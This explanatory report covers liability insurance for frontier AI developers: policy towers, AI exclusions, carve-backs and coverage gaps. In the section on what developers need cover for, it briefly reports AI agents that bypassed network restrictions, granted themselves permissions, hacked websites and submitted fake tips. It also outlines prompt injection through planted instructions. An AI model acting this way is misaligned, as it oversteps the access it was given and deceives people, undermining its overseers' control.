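# Tailored insurance policies for frontier AI developers

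## How liability insurance works and what AI developers buy it for

Liability insurance pays what the buyer owes to others for harm the buyer has caused, and usually the cost of fighting the claim, in return for a premium. Most businesses buy it on standard forms. Companies with large or unusual risks negotiate a tailored wording, also called a manuscript wording, which is policy language that underwriters, brokers and lawyers draft for one buyer.

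Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, face large and unusual risks that no standard policy fits. Brokers told the Wall Street Journal that AI companies do hold the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber insurance (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, syndicated by Hindustan Times). The problem is the size of the potential liabilities, which insurers that specialise in AI put at tens of billions of dollars for the biggest companies, possibly hundreds. These insurers sell AI cover, so their estimate deserves some caution, but Anthropic has told investors something similar. In the registration statement for its stock-market listing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company warned that even the whole insurance industry might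 lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies use these filings to disclose what could go wrong, so this is a warning and not a forecast.

No frontier developer's complete policy appears to be public. Outsiders learn about these policies from forms that insurers file with US state regulators, prospectus disclosures, insurers' own documents, press reports and research. These sources carry different weight, since a filed form fixes the words an insurer may use, while a product page is an advertisement.

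A company with billions in the bank still has reasons to buy a policy that covers far less than its worst-case loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats spreading risk as insurance's central role, but adds that large firms also buy it for the insurer's skill in preventing losses and handling claims. According to the Wall Street Journal article, a policy also shows nervous regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk and will stake money on it. However, insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that buyers have less incentive to prevent losses that someone else will pay for. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a firm that certifies and insures AI agents, lists insurers' remedies: leaving part of each loss with the buyer, pricing buyers individually, monitoring them, making cover conditional on safety practices,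 and refusing claims when a buyer breaks the terms.

### How a large company's cover is put together

A company that wants a large policy hires a broker, who represents the buyer and takes the risk to underwriters, who decide for an insurer whether to accept a risk and on what terms. Much unusual risk goes to Lloyd's of London, a marketplace in which separately funded groups called syndicates each take a share of the same policy. According to Leader's Edge (2022), the broker first works out cover and price with one specialist underwriter, the lead, and records them in a document called a slip. The broker then takes the slip to other insurers in the market, called following insurers, who sign for shares until the total reaches the amount the client wants.

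The lead insurer has most of the influence over a shared policy. Lloyd's Market Association's *Lead and Follow in the Lloyd's and London Market* (2026) lists setting the wording, price and structure of the programme and controlling claims among the advantages of leading. When a claim comes in, every insurer sees it at once but only the lead has to respond, according to Lloyd's. Underwriters who answered the association's survey said they led about 40% of their premium, but its consultants judged that much of this was leading only in a technical sense, without any real part in shaping the risk. Any shortage of real leaders matters more for an AI developer than for, say, a shipowner, because where no accepted wording exists, somebody has to write one before other insurers can follow it.

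One insurer will seldom cover the whole amount. According to Allianz Commercial's *What is D&O Insurance?* (2022), directors' and officers' insurance usually requires a group of insurers once the limit (the most a policy pays) reaches about $30 million. The group stacks its policies in a tower. The insured company pays the first part of any loss itself (the retention). The primary policy pays next, and when claims have used it up, the first excess policy takes over, and so on up the tower. Insurers can also split one layer between them in fixed proportions. Each dollar of cover costs less in the higher layers because they are less likely to pay. Within a policy, a sublimit puts a lower cap on one kind of loss.

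Individual layers can be small. Chubb advertises high excess policies from its Bermuda operation with a maximum limit of $25 million, which apply only after $25 million or $100 million of other cover is used up. A company needs twenty layers of that size to reach $500 million of cover.

Each layer is a separate contract, and this can be expensive for the policyholder. Canadian Underwriter recounts the case of Allmerica Financial, which settled a class action over its life insurance sales for $39.4 million in 1999. Allmerica had a $2.5 million retention, a $20 million primary policy and $10 million of excess cover from Lloyd's, so it would have had to pay $6.9 million beyond its retention even if both insurers had paid in full. The primary insurer agreed to the settlement, but Lloyd's declined, citing exclusions in the primary policy. The courts held that an excess insurer does not have to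 accept the primary insurer's decision. If the primary insurer paid its full limit and Lloyd's paid nothing, Allmerica bore $19.4 million, about half the settlement.

That excess policy was a "follow form" policy, which adopts the terms of the policy beneath it. Lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler describe five-page excess policies that sit above a 98-page primary policy, and they note that both defence costs and settlements use up a layer's limit. PropertyCasualty360's *Coverage Layers* (2025) warns that excess policies should be as broad as the ones they follow but seldom are. So after a developer negotiates good AI wording with its lead insurer, its broker must negotiate it again for every layer above.

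Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. The developer is not a party to it, but its terms affect the developer. An insurer whose reinsurance excludes AI losses would have to bear any such loss alone, so it has a strong reason to write the same exclusion into the developer's policy.

Policies also differ in which year's contract pays. An occurrence policy, the usual form for general liability, covers injury that happens during the policy period, however late the lawsuit comes. A claims-made policy covers claims first made during the policy period, often over conduct in earlier years. Directors' and officers', cyber, and technology errors and omissions policies are usually claims-made, and commonly exclude conduct before a set date. Suppose a chatbot user is harmed in 2025 and sues in 2027. The 2025 policy applies if the cover is occurrence-based, but if it is claims-made, the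 2027 policy applies, including any AI exclusion the insurer added at renewal in 2026. A new exclusion can therefore end claims-made cover for past conduct, but it doesn't change the terms of earlier general liability policies.

A tailored policy is usually a standard printed form with endorsements attached, which are documents that add, remove or change cover. Many endorsements are exclusions, which remove a kind of loss from the policy. Buyers then bargain for carve-backs, which are exceptions to an exclusion that restore cover for specified claims.

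### Five kinds of policy

Commercial general liability insurance covers bodily injury and property damage to third parties caused by an "occurrence", meaning an accident. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some other wrongs done through words or images.

Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) covers claims that a technology product or service failed, or that the supplier was careless in providing it. The typical claimant is a business customer that has lost money.

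Cyber insurance pays a company's own costs after a security breach, such as investigation, notices to customers and lost income. It also pays claims by people whose data the breach exposed.

Media liability insurance covers wrongs a company commits through the content it publishes, mainly defamation, invasion of privacy, and infringement of copyright or trade marks.

Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) covers managers against claims over how they ran the company. Allianz Commercial divides it into three parts: Side A pays managers whom the company cannot reimburse, Side B repays the company when it reimburses them, and Side C covers a listed company itself against claims about its securities. D&O does not cover deliberate fraud.

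### One injured user, five policies

Suppose a chatbot gives a user bad advice about medication. The user follows it, ends up in hospital, and sues the developer for negligence and defective design.

General liability insurance may not cover the claim, even though the user suffered a bodily injury. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* notes that insurers may dispute whether harm from an AI system is an occurrence. An insurer could argue that the chatbot did what the developer built it to do, which was to give answers. The developer could reply that nobody intended this answer or this injury, so it was an accident in the ordinary sense of the word. The insurer may also be able to rely on an exclusion for professional or technology services, or on one of the new AI exclusions if the policy has one.

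The claim also fits tech E&O, because the complaint is that a technology product failed, but the policy may exclude bodily injury. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* lists bodily injury exclusions among the older, standard clauses that insurers may use against AI claims in E&O and D&O policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used public documents to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, found that tech E&O also often excludes or under-insures AI that a company develops in-house. The developer could collect from neither policy if its general liability insurer calls the claim a technology failure and its E&O insurer calls it a bodily injury.

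Cyber insurance is a poor fit because nobody broke into a computer system. But Thomas Bentz, a partner at the law firm Holland & Knight, told IAPP that the industry was still working out whether bodily injury from an AI program belongs under general liability or cyber insurance. The argument for cyber is stronger if an attacker caused the bad advice, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the chatbot read. Leung and colleagues point out that cover then depends on whether the attack counts as "unauthorized access" to a computer system.

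Media insurance would matter if the chatbot had libelled the user. A developer might argue that the chatbot's reply is published content, but media policies cover named wrongs, which do not normally include physical injury.

D&O does not cover the injury itself either, although it may cover claims that result from it. If the share price falls and investors sue because the company had overstated its safety testing, their suit is a securities claim under Side C. Coverage can then depend on the wording of the bodily injury exclusion. An exclusion of claims "for" bodily injury does not bar the investors' suit, because they are suing for lost money. An exclusion of claims "arising out of" bodily injury may bar it, unless the broker has obtained a carve-back for shareholder claims.

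### What developers need cover for

The largest known bill so far came from a copyright suit over training data, which Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) calls it the largest copyright settlement in history. Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The settlement left the legal question open, and OpenAI and Meta also face copyright suits.

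Developers also face claims for injury to users. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT about his mental health, sued OpenAI over a design that they say fostered psychological dependency. Other suits allege that chatbots encouraged murder. Insurers have no verdict against a chatbot maker from which to estimate damages for such a death. The closest comparison in EconoFact's account is a 2025 case in which a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its driving software and awarded more than $240 million. Section 230, a 1996 provision of US law, largely protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics, which the Wall Street Journal article cites, thinks it may protect AI companies less because they contribute materially to the content themselves. That would also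 weaken a developer's defense in a defamation case, such as one where a model invents a crime and attributes it to a real person.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, add unauthorised acts to the list. Anthropic told investors that models had bypassed network restrictions and granted themselves permissions. The Wall Street Journal article mentions agents that hacked into websites and one that submitted fake tips about unsolved murders. Misuse by third parties is a separate exposure because a person intends the harm and the model helps. Criminals or terrorists might use a model for cyberattacks or work on biological or chemical weapons, and victims would look for a defendant with money.

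Shareholder suits can follow from any of these, and a stock-market listing makes them more likely, since misstatements in a prospectus are a standard source of D&O claims, according to Allianz Commercial. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising D&O costs, a demand for information from the US Federal Trade Commission, and uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Insurers may resist paying on such promises, since contractual liability is another of the ordinary exclusions Bloomberg Law lists. Some regulatory fines cannot legally be insured.

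The number of suits is certainly rising. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, counted 978% more generative AI lawsuits in the United States in 2025 than in 2021. That percentage needs care because few people used generative AI in 2021, so the starting count was low, and because Testudo, one of Gallagher Re's partners in the study, sells AI insurance.

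### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers have long used a rough list of conditions to judge whether a risk is insurable. Leung and colleagues condense an older list of eight into six, and this report combines their sixth, the absence of intentional harm, with their first, that losses should be accidental. The other four are that insurers should be able to estimate how likely and how large losses are, one buyer's loss should not cause another's, the largest possible loss should be bounded, and the premium should be acceptable to both insurer and buyer. Frontier AI makes all five conditions harder to meet, some more than others.

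Training a model on copyrighted books is a decision, not an accident, even if the company believed it was lawful. Agent failures are harder to classify. Leung and colleagues discuss agents that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages out, which together let an attacker steal the data through planted instructions. Whether a loss happens then depends more on how somebody set up the agent than on chance. In a dispute, Anthropic's admission that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior" could support either the view that a harmful output is an accident or the view that the developer expected some harmful outputs.

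Insurers rely on past claims to assess risk, and EconoFact reports that they have no reliable data on AI incidents. More years of data may help less than usual because AI models keep changing, and a developer can easily replace the model an underwriter examined before a one-year policy ends.

The developer's position differs most from its customers' on independence. Insurers rely on pooling many separate risks, so that a few bad ones hardly move the average. In the scoring by Leung and colleagues, hallucination (a model's confident false statement) passes every test, partly because one company's chatbot error is often unrelated to another's. The dependence of many firms on a single underlying model fails the tests of independence, boundedness and affordability. The developer supplies that model, and a flaw in it can produce errors at thousands of customers in the same week, so hallucination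 looks much less insurable for the developer than for its customers.

A policy limit caps what an insurer pays on one policy. The developer still bears any loss above the limit, and an insurer that has sold policies to hundreds of firms using the same model may have to pay on many of them at once. Losses can be much larger than the limits available. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, told the Wall Street Journal that its policy for AI model errors covers up to $50 million. Anthropic's copyright settlement was thirty times that amount, though it was a different kind of loss.

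Developers seem willing to pay the premium. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says in the same article that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that nobody offers it. An insurer that cannot estimate the odds of a loss has to charge more for the uncertainty or limit how much cover it sells, and at present insurers mostly limit how much they sell.

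### Silent and affirmative cover

The injured user's claim is uncertain because most policies in force do not expressly include or exclude AI losses. Insurers call this silent AI cover, and payment under it depends on general wording written for other risks. Affirmative AI cover names AI losses as insured. Aon, a broker, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' current AI risk is silent. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, summarises a report led by AIUC that found this silent risk concentrated in cyber, D&O, general liability and tech E&O policies.

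The term comes from "silent cyber". After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, insurers found cyber losses under policies that had not been priced for them, and Lloyd's later required property policies to either include or exclude such losses. Leung and colleagues think the AI version is harder to sort out. The usual question with cyber is whether a cyber event caused an ordinary loss, whereas with AI the parties may have to argue over whether the system caused the loss, was the tool someone used to cause it, was the product that failed, or just happened to be there.

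Bloomberg Law observes that many older policies grant broad cover and have no AI exclusion, so a claimant can be better off with one of them than with a new AI policy. Affirmative cover also has gaps. Some products insure only a scheduled model, an AI system listed in the policy, and only for its declared use. Carrier Management (2026) describes endorsements that add an "AI services wrongful act" or an "AI products wrongful act" to existing policies. These serve companies that build AI more than companies that use it, but many of the new endorsements define the covered causes of loss so narrowly that an incident can fall outside all of them.

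It is hard to say how much affirmative cover exists. Leung and colleagues found a public position on 461 pairings of a threat with a product, and classed 52.7% as affirmative, 27.5% as silent and 19.7% as excluded. This does not contradict Aon, because the count gives a small specialist product the same weight as an entire class of standard policies. The count also assumes that insurers' marketing is accurate, so the researchers call their affirmative share an upper bound.

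When a policy is silent on AI, the insurer carries losses it never charged for, and insurers are now stating what they cover in one line of insurance after another. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, calls the danger for buyers "gap risk". Each insurer narrows its own policy without regard to the others, so a developer that holds all five policies can have a loss that none of them covers.

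## Excluding AI from standard policies: insurers' reasons and policyholders' replies

Insurers' main argument for excluding AI is that they never charged for covering it. An underwriter who priced a general liability policy in 2021 was considering falls, fires and defective goods, not chatbots. *The AI Exclusion Wave* in National Law Review reports the industry's view that an insurer without an exclusion must either carry this unpriced cover or refuse to insure businesses that use AI. With an exclusion, it can continue to cover those businesses' other risks. That compromise suits a hotel, which loses a small part of its cover, but it leaves a frontier developer with very little.

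Insurers also lack past claims on which to base prices. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* reports that American International Group (AIG), a large US commercial insurer, told the Illinois insurance regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that the chance of events leading to claims would "likely increase over time". This was a forecast and did not describe claims AIG had already paid.

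Some insurers doubt that they could price AI at all. Dennis Bertram, head of European cyber insurance at Mosaic, told the Financial Times that insurers increasingly see AI outputs as too uncertain to insure. Mosaic specializes in this kind of risk and covers software with AI features. But it will not underwrite large language models such as ChatGPT, the product that frontier developers sell, and calls their outputs "a black box", according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*.

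Insurers also worry about the scale of a mistake. Another National Law Review article contrasts an employee's bad email, which reaches one customer, with a bad chatbot answer, which may reach thousands. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, and that the harder problem is one model's failure producing thousands of claims at once.

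### The silent cyber precedent

Insurers have removed an unpriced technology risk from ordinary policies before. Ten years ago, a cyberattack victim was most likely to find cover in its general liability policy, according to National Law Review. After the NotPetya attack, Lloyd's required property policies to state whether they covered cyber losses.

This precedent supports clear wording more than it supports exclusion. An insurer could obey the Lloyd's rule by granting cover, whereas the standard AI forms now circulating in the United States only remove it. Rosanes notes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when the standard general liability form changed. He draws on a review by Trades Coverage, a licensed insurance marketplace, which found no equivalent AI product for contractors from admitted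 insurers (those licensed by a state that also regulates their policy forms).

Frontier developers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. The law firm Hunton reports that Anthropic told investors the market for AI-specific insurance was "nascent and evolving" and that it might be unable to get some cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Fenwick thinks AI is following the path of cyber insurance, but faster, with insurers moving less uniformly and losses arising in more places, including the everyday software that employees use.

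### What Verisk's forms remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard policy language that most US commercial insurers use. It developed its generative AI exclusions after insurers asked for them, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. ISO published the forms in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to adopt them and whether to attach one to a particular policy.

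The two main parts of a general liability policy are Coverage A, for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B, for personal and advertising injury. The broadest ISO form, CG 40 47, excludes losses "arising out of" generative AI from both. CG 40 48 excludes them from Coverage B only. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI from a separate coverage part for products and completed operations. That part insures a company against harm from its goods or finished work after it has handed them over.

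Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because, it says, an AI-generated search summary invented a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. According to aicentral, the company blames the summary for $25 million in lost sales in 2024. Defamation falls under Coverage B, so either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would remove a business's general liability cover for a claim like this. If the summary had instead given bad wiring instructions that started a fire, only CG 40 47 would remove cover. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* points out that the exclusions apply whether a company built the AI tool or obtained it from a supplier.

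All three forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, sound, video or code. Verisk based this on definitions from government sources and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state regulators coordinate.

The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was doing when the loss happened. A language model that a warehouse uses only to sort messages into folders qualifies because it can write text. It is less clear whether a fraud-detection program creates a "response" when it returns a score. The forms' full text, in PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025), does not limit the exclusion to the policyholder's own use of AI and has no carve-backs, so an insurer could rely on the exclusion when a supplier, a customer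 or a criminal used the AI.

PropertyCasualty360's analysis describes the generative AI exclusion forms as clarifying that general liability insurance was never meant to cover this risk. But it also says that adding one to a policy will generally reduce cover, because nothing specifically excluded generative AI before. In court, an insurer defending a claim under an older policy will use the first point to argue that the policy never covered AI, and the policyholder will use the second to ask why the insurer needed a new exclusion.

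### Berkley's absolute exclusion

W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has written a much wider exclusion for its D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies. (Fiduciary liability policies cover people who run employee benefit plans.) National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the exclusion in full. It removes coverage for claims based on, arising from or attributable to the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, whoever built or used it. It also removes coverage for claims about the company's statements on AI, breaches of laws that regulate AI, and demands that the company investigate or respond to AI's risks.

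Berkley's definition of AI closely follows the one in the European Union's AI Act. The Act refers to systems that operate with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. Berkley leaves out both features, so its definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a lawyer's presentation to a Lloyd's Market Association forum, includes both texts and uses Berkley's wording as its example of an absolute exclusion.

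Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, written by lawyers who take the policyholder's side, argues that these exclusions could cover automated tools that companies used for years before generative AI. Harrington's *AI Exclusions* (2026) tests the wording by replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "computers" and concludes that a policy with such a clause would be useless, because nearly everything in business involves a computer.

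The comparison is close to the truth for a frontier developer, though it exaggerates the position of most companies, at least for now. Suppose a developer accepts the exclusion in its E&O and D&O policies. If a business customer sues because the model corrupted its accounts, the exclusion applies because the developer built the AI, and the form also lists any product that incorporates AI. If investors sue because the company overstated its safety testing, the exclusion for statements about AI applies. If a regulator orders the company to investigate a dangerous capability, the exclusion for regulatory demands applies. If shareholders sue the board for careless supervision of a model release, the insurer can cite the wording on inadequate AI policies and procedures.

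The developer would keep cover for claims unrelated to its business, such as a suit over a director's undisclosed interest in an office lease. Even a dispute about ordinary accounting might be excluded, since nearly all of the revenue in the accounts comes from AI.

According to Policyholder Pulse, courts may refuse to apply the exclusion this far. US courts have often held that an exclusion cannot "swallow" the cover that a policy promises, and this argument is strongest for companies whose business depends on AI. An insurer can reasonably reply that a frontier developer employs specialist brokers and lawyers and can hardly claim to have misunderstood such a plainly worded exclusion. National Law Review reports that courts have not yet tested these blanket exclusions. A developer might eventually win, but would have to pay its own lawyers in the meantime.

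Other insurers have written their own exclusions. Hamilton Insurance Group has used one for claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI, and its listed examples include Bard, a chatbot name Google has since dropped. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote an exclusion with the same phrase that also expressly removes cover for defence costs. It applies only to use "by the insured", which makes it narrower than Verisk's exclusion, but the phrase "in any way involving" allows a looser connection between the AI and the claim.

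### How many insurers use the exclusions

The figure usually cited for uptake is 2,369 generative AI exclusions in force by mid-2026, across every state except Minnesota. It comes from the Trades Coverage review, which found 4,078 state-level filing records up to 31 July 2026, including those not yet in force. Of these, 3,955 were for insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy, including general liability, umbrella and excess cover, and E&O. Insurers began filing a month after ISO published its forms, and filings peaked at 413 in February.

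These are records of filings, not policies. Each record covers one state, so an insurer that files the same exclusion nationwide presumably accounts for dozens of them. An exclusion "in force" is one that the insurer may now use, and it could be on thousands of policies or none. Rosanes (2026) treats filing records as policies in the headline *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, and Bloomberg Law describes all 2,369 as general liability exclusions, although the review covered several kinds of insurance.

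AIG illustrates the difference between filing an exclusion and using it. By April 2026, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to adopt the ISO forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes. But AIG told the Financial Times that it "has no plans to implement them at this time", as PYMNTS reported. In October 2026 an AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company automatically adopts ISO's standard forms, which he called "common practice across the industry" (Hindustan Times). AIG's filing in Illinois was not purely routine, since the reasons it gave the regulator were specific to generative AI, but neither of its public statements suggests it was attaching the exclusions to policies.

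Forecasts of rapid use have come from people with a commercial interest. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo, which designed a policy to replace the excluded cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusion forms immediately. Bloomberg Law still called the rollout limited in its article on Anthropic's stock-market listing. But Alana McMullin, a partner at the law firm Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that insurers were "moving very quickly to limit this exposure" (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). She said this in July, five months after monthly filings peaked, though the total was still growing.

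The count of 2,369 is least useful for the policies that frontier developers buy, because it covers only admitted insurers. Large or unusual risks often go to non-admitted insurers, which do not have to file their forms in the same way. Independent Agent reports that some of these insurers already use AI exclusions. Every policy in a developer's tower could contain such an exclusion without being included in the count.

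Use of AI exclusions also differs by type of policy. Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of AI cover for now, and some cyber insurers have added endorsements confirming cover for deepfake fraud. Some tech E&O insurers reportedly refuse to cover liability for AI outputs. The broadest exclusions have appeared in D&O and other management policies, which matters to a developer about to go public. Verisk is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents.

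### Marsh's letter and the case for leaving policies alone

The strongest opposition has come from Marsh, the largest insurance broker. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs its insurance broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that would "increase coverage uncertainty and increase disputes". According to a copy of the letter that the Wall Street Journal saw, Marsh will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposes AI exclusions.

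Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported similar criticism from John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, who warned of "real confusion and uncertainty". A French version of the same Reuters report, *Les exclusions générales relatives à l'IA dans les polices d'assurance*, adds that Doyle cited the very small number of losses so far in support. Insurers cite the same lack of losses as a reason they cannot set a price, so it does not settle the argument.

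Studer argues that AI mostly changes risks that insurers already cover, and that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. For example, a lorry might hit a pedestrian after AI software planned its route and wrote the driver's schedule. If the policy has no AI exclusion, the insurer looks at the crash and the driver. An exclusion would also force both sides to pay experts to argue over whether a different schedule would have prevented the crash.

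This argument is convincing for ordinary businesses, though Marsh represents insurance buyers and has a commercial interest in making it. It helps frontier developers less, because they can only go elsewhere if other insurers want their business, and Studer himself says there is "too little capacity" for the risks that the AI boom is creating. He also accepts in his letter that AI agents and autonomous decisions create "genuinely novel exposures", which insurers, brokers and clients will have to work out together. This matters for the developers because selling such agents is a growing part of their business.

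Policyholders' lawyers add that existing policies already cover many AI claims. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) lists examples. D&O and cyber policies may cover investigations and investor suits over exaggerated statements about AI. Cyber, tech E&O or general liability policies may cover privacy claims over biometric data. Cyber or property insurance may pay for income lost when an AI logistics system fails. Fenwick explains that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology involved. An investor who relied on a false statement has the same claim whether the statement was about AI or oil reserves.

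If a policy contains an AI exclusion, Policyholder Pulse suggests several ways to resist it. Courts read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, and they have found cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. Where a lawsuit mixes excluded and covered allegations, an insurer with a duty to defend generally has to defend all of it. This helps policyholders under general liability insurance, but less under the D&O policies of listed companies, which commonly reimburse legal costs and leave the parties to argue over how to divide them.

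Policyholders can also argue that if an insurer needed to exclude AI in 2026, its 2022 and 2023 policies must have covered it. A developer that held occurrence policies while selling chatbots in those years may have cover that it can no longer buy.

### Older exclusions that can catch AI claims

Existing policies contain many older exclusions, which weakens the argument that they already cover AI. According to Bloomberg Law, policyholders should worry more about these than about the new AI exclusions, because the new ones are still uncommon and easier to spot.

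General liability policies often exclude professional services, and an insurer might say that a chatbot giving medical or legal advice was providing such a service. The policyholder could turn to E&O insurance, but National Law Review warns that an E&O insurer may argue that relying on AI output is not the exercise of professional judgment. Two insurers could therefore refuse the same claim for opposite reasons. D&O policies may also exclude professional services, and a broadly worded exclusion can affect coverage for a shareholder suit that follows a product failure.

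Intellectual property exclusions matter because the copyright claims against developers are large. The standard general liability form covers copyright infringement only in the policyholder's own advertisement. Training a model on pirated books is not advertising, so even without an AI exclusion, that policy would be of little use in a case like the one Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Directors and officers (D&O) and errors and omissions (E&O) policies often exclude intellectual property claims too, and a developer would need to negotiate an exception.

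When a chatbot injures a user, a bodily injury exclusion already lets the developer's E&O insurer refuse the claim and point to the developer's general liability insurer. If the general liability policy carries the new AI exclusion, CG 40 47, that insurer can refuse too, and neither has to prove that the other is responsible.

Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow AI cover by revising a definition, a basic form or a carve-back, without adding anything called an AI exclusion. A buyer who checks only the list of endorsements may miss the change until the insurer refuses a claim.

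### Negotiating the wording: one accident, two versions

Much of the negotiation is about the words that connect AI to the claim. An insurer relying on "arising out of" does not have to show that AI was the only or main cause of a loss. The word "for", as in a bodily injury exclusion, limits the clause to what the claimant is suing over.

Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives the example of a shop drawing, a detailed plan for making or fitting a part, that contains an AI error and contributes to a structural failure. The broker warns that an insurer may refuse the claim even if the project's staff had reviewed and approved the drawing. Suppose a frontier developer's chatbot produced such a drawing for a walkway, and the contractor also used weak steel. The walkway collapses, and an injured pedestrian sues the contractor and the developer for $10 million. The developer's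 share price falls, and investors sue its directors because the company had advertised the chatbot as reliable for engineering.

If the contractor's general liability policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion, the insurer can argue that the whole $10 million arises out of generative AI. The steel may have mattered more, but that makes no difference because, as Rosanes notes, the exclusion depends on a connection with AI, not on how much of the work AI did. The contractor would reply that the weak steel alone would have brought the walkway down, and that the allegation about the steel obliges the insurer to defend the case. The contractor is in a much better position if the policy excludes only claims "for errors in content produced by generative AI", because the pedestrian is suing it for building an unsafe walkway. The insurer can then dispute only the part of the claim that concerns the drawing.

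The developer gains little from the same change. The pedestrian alleges that the developer's chatbot produced a faulty drawing. That is a claim "for" an AI error even if a court reads the words narrowly, so the developer's general liability insurer can refuse to cover it under either version.

Berkley's exclusion, however, would remove the investors' suit from the D&O policy, because the suit concerns statements about AI. The narrower exclusion would leave it covered, because the investors are suing for misleading statements and lost money. A frontier developer therefore benefits most from "for" wording in its D&O policy. For injuries and product failures, it needs a carve-back or a policy that expressly covers them.

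Policyholders can also negotiate how an exclusion defines AI. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, asks whether a policyholder, or even the insurer, can tell which automated systems an AI exclusion applies to. Hopkins's presentation shows how much definitions vary. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, calls AI "a technology that is autonomous", which might leave out a drawing tool that a person instructs and checks. Berkley's definition would include it. Bloomberg Law warns against open-ended additions such as "similar automated decision-making systems". Any sensible definition would include a frontier model, but a developer can still use a narrower one to protect cover for its other systems, such as accounting software or the equipment that controls a data centre.

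Carve-backs are more useful to developers. A company could accept an AI exclusion in its D&O policy if the exclusion does not apply to securities claims, defence costs, or individual directors whom the company cannot reimburse. It could also ask for an exception in its general liability policy for bodily injury up to a sublimit. A carve-back applies only to the exclusion that contains it, so the professional services exclusion can still bar a securities claim that the AI exclusion does not. The broker also has to obtain matching terms from the excess insurers.

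When insurers will not change their wording, a company can try to fill the gaps with difference-in-conditions cover, a separate policy that pays where the main policies do not because their terms are narrower. Fenwick describes a version that pays when an AI exclusion or a narrow definition defeats a claim, or when a sublimit is too small. If a developer has a $20 million loss and its cyber policy caps AI losses at $5 million, the difference-in-conditions policy would pay the other $15 million, if its own limit is high enough. If the cyber insurer paid nothing because of an exclusion, the difference-in-conditions policy could pay the full $20 million, less any retention. Its wording has to match the exclusions in the other policies closely, or it will leave gaps.

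A developer still has to find an insurer to provide the difference-in-conditions cover. According to Independent Agent, Testudo planned at its launch not to insure companies that develop generative AI, because it considered them already covered by traditional policies such as tech E&O. Under that plan, a developer whose E&O insurer has excluded AI could not buy cover from Testudo. Fenwick suggests buying the difference-in-conditions cover from a captive, an insurance company that the developer owns. The developer's lawyers can then write the terms they want, but the captive pays claims with the developer's own money unless it buys reinsurance.

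## Separate AI policies for systems that have been tested

A company that cannot remove an AI exclusion from its ordinary policies can look for a separate AI policy, which several firms now sell. These firms argue that AI is insurable today if the policy names the system, the kind of failure and the test the system has passed. For example, an underwriter who has compared three years of predictions from a bank's fraud-detection model with actual outcomes can estimate how often the model will fail next year, while an underwriter pricing the bank's general liability policy knows almost nothing about the model.

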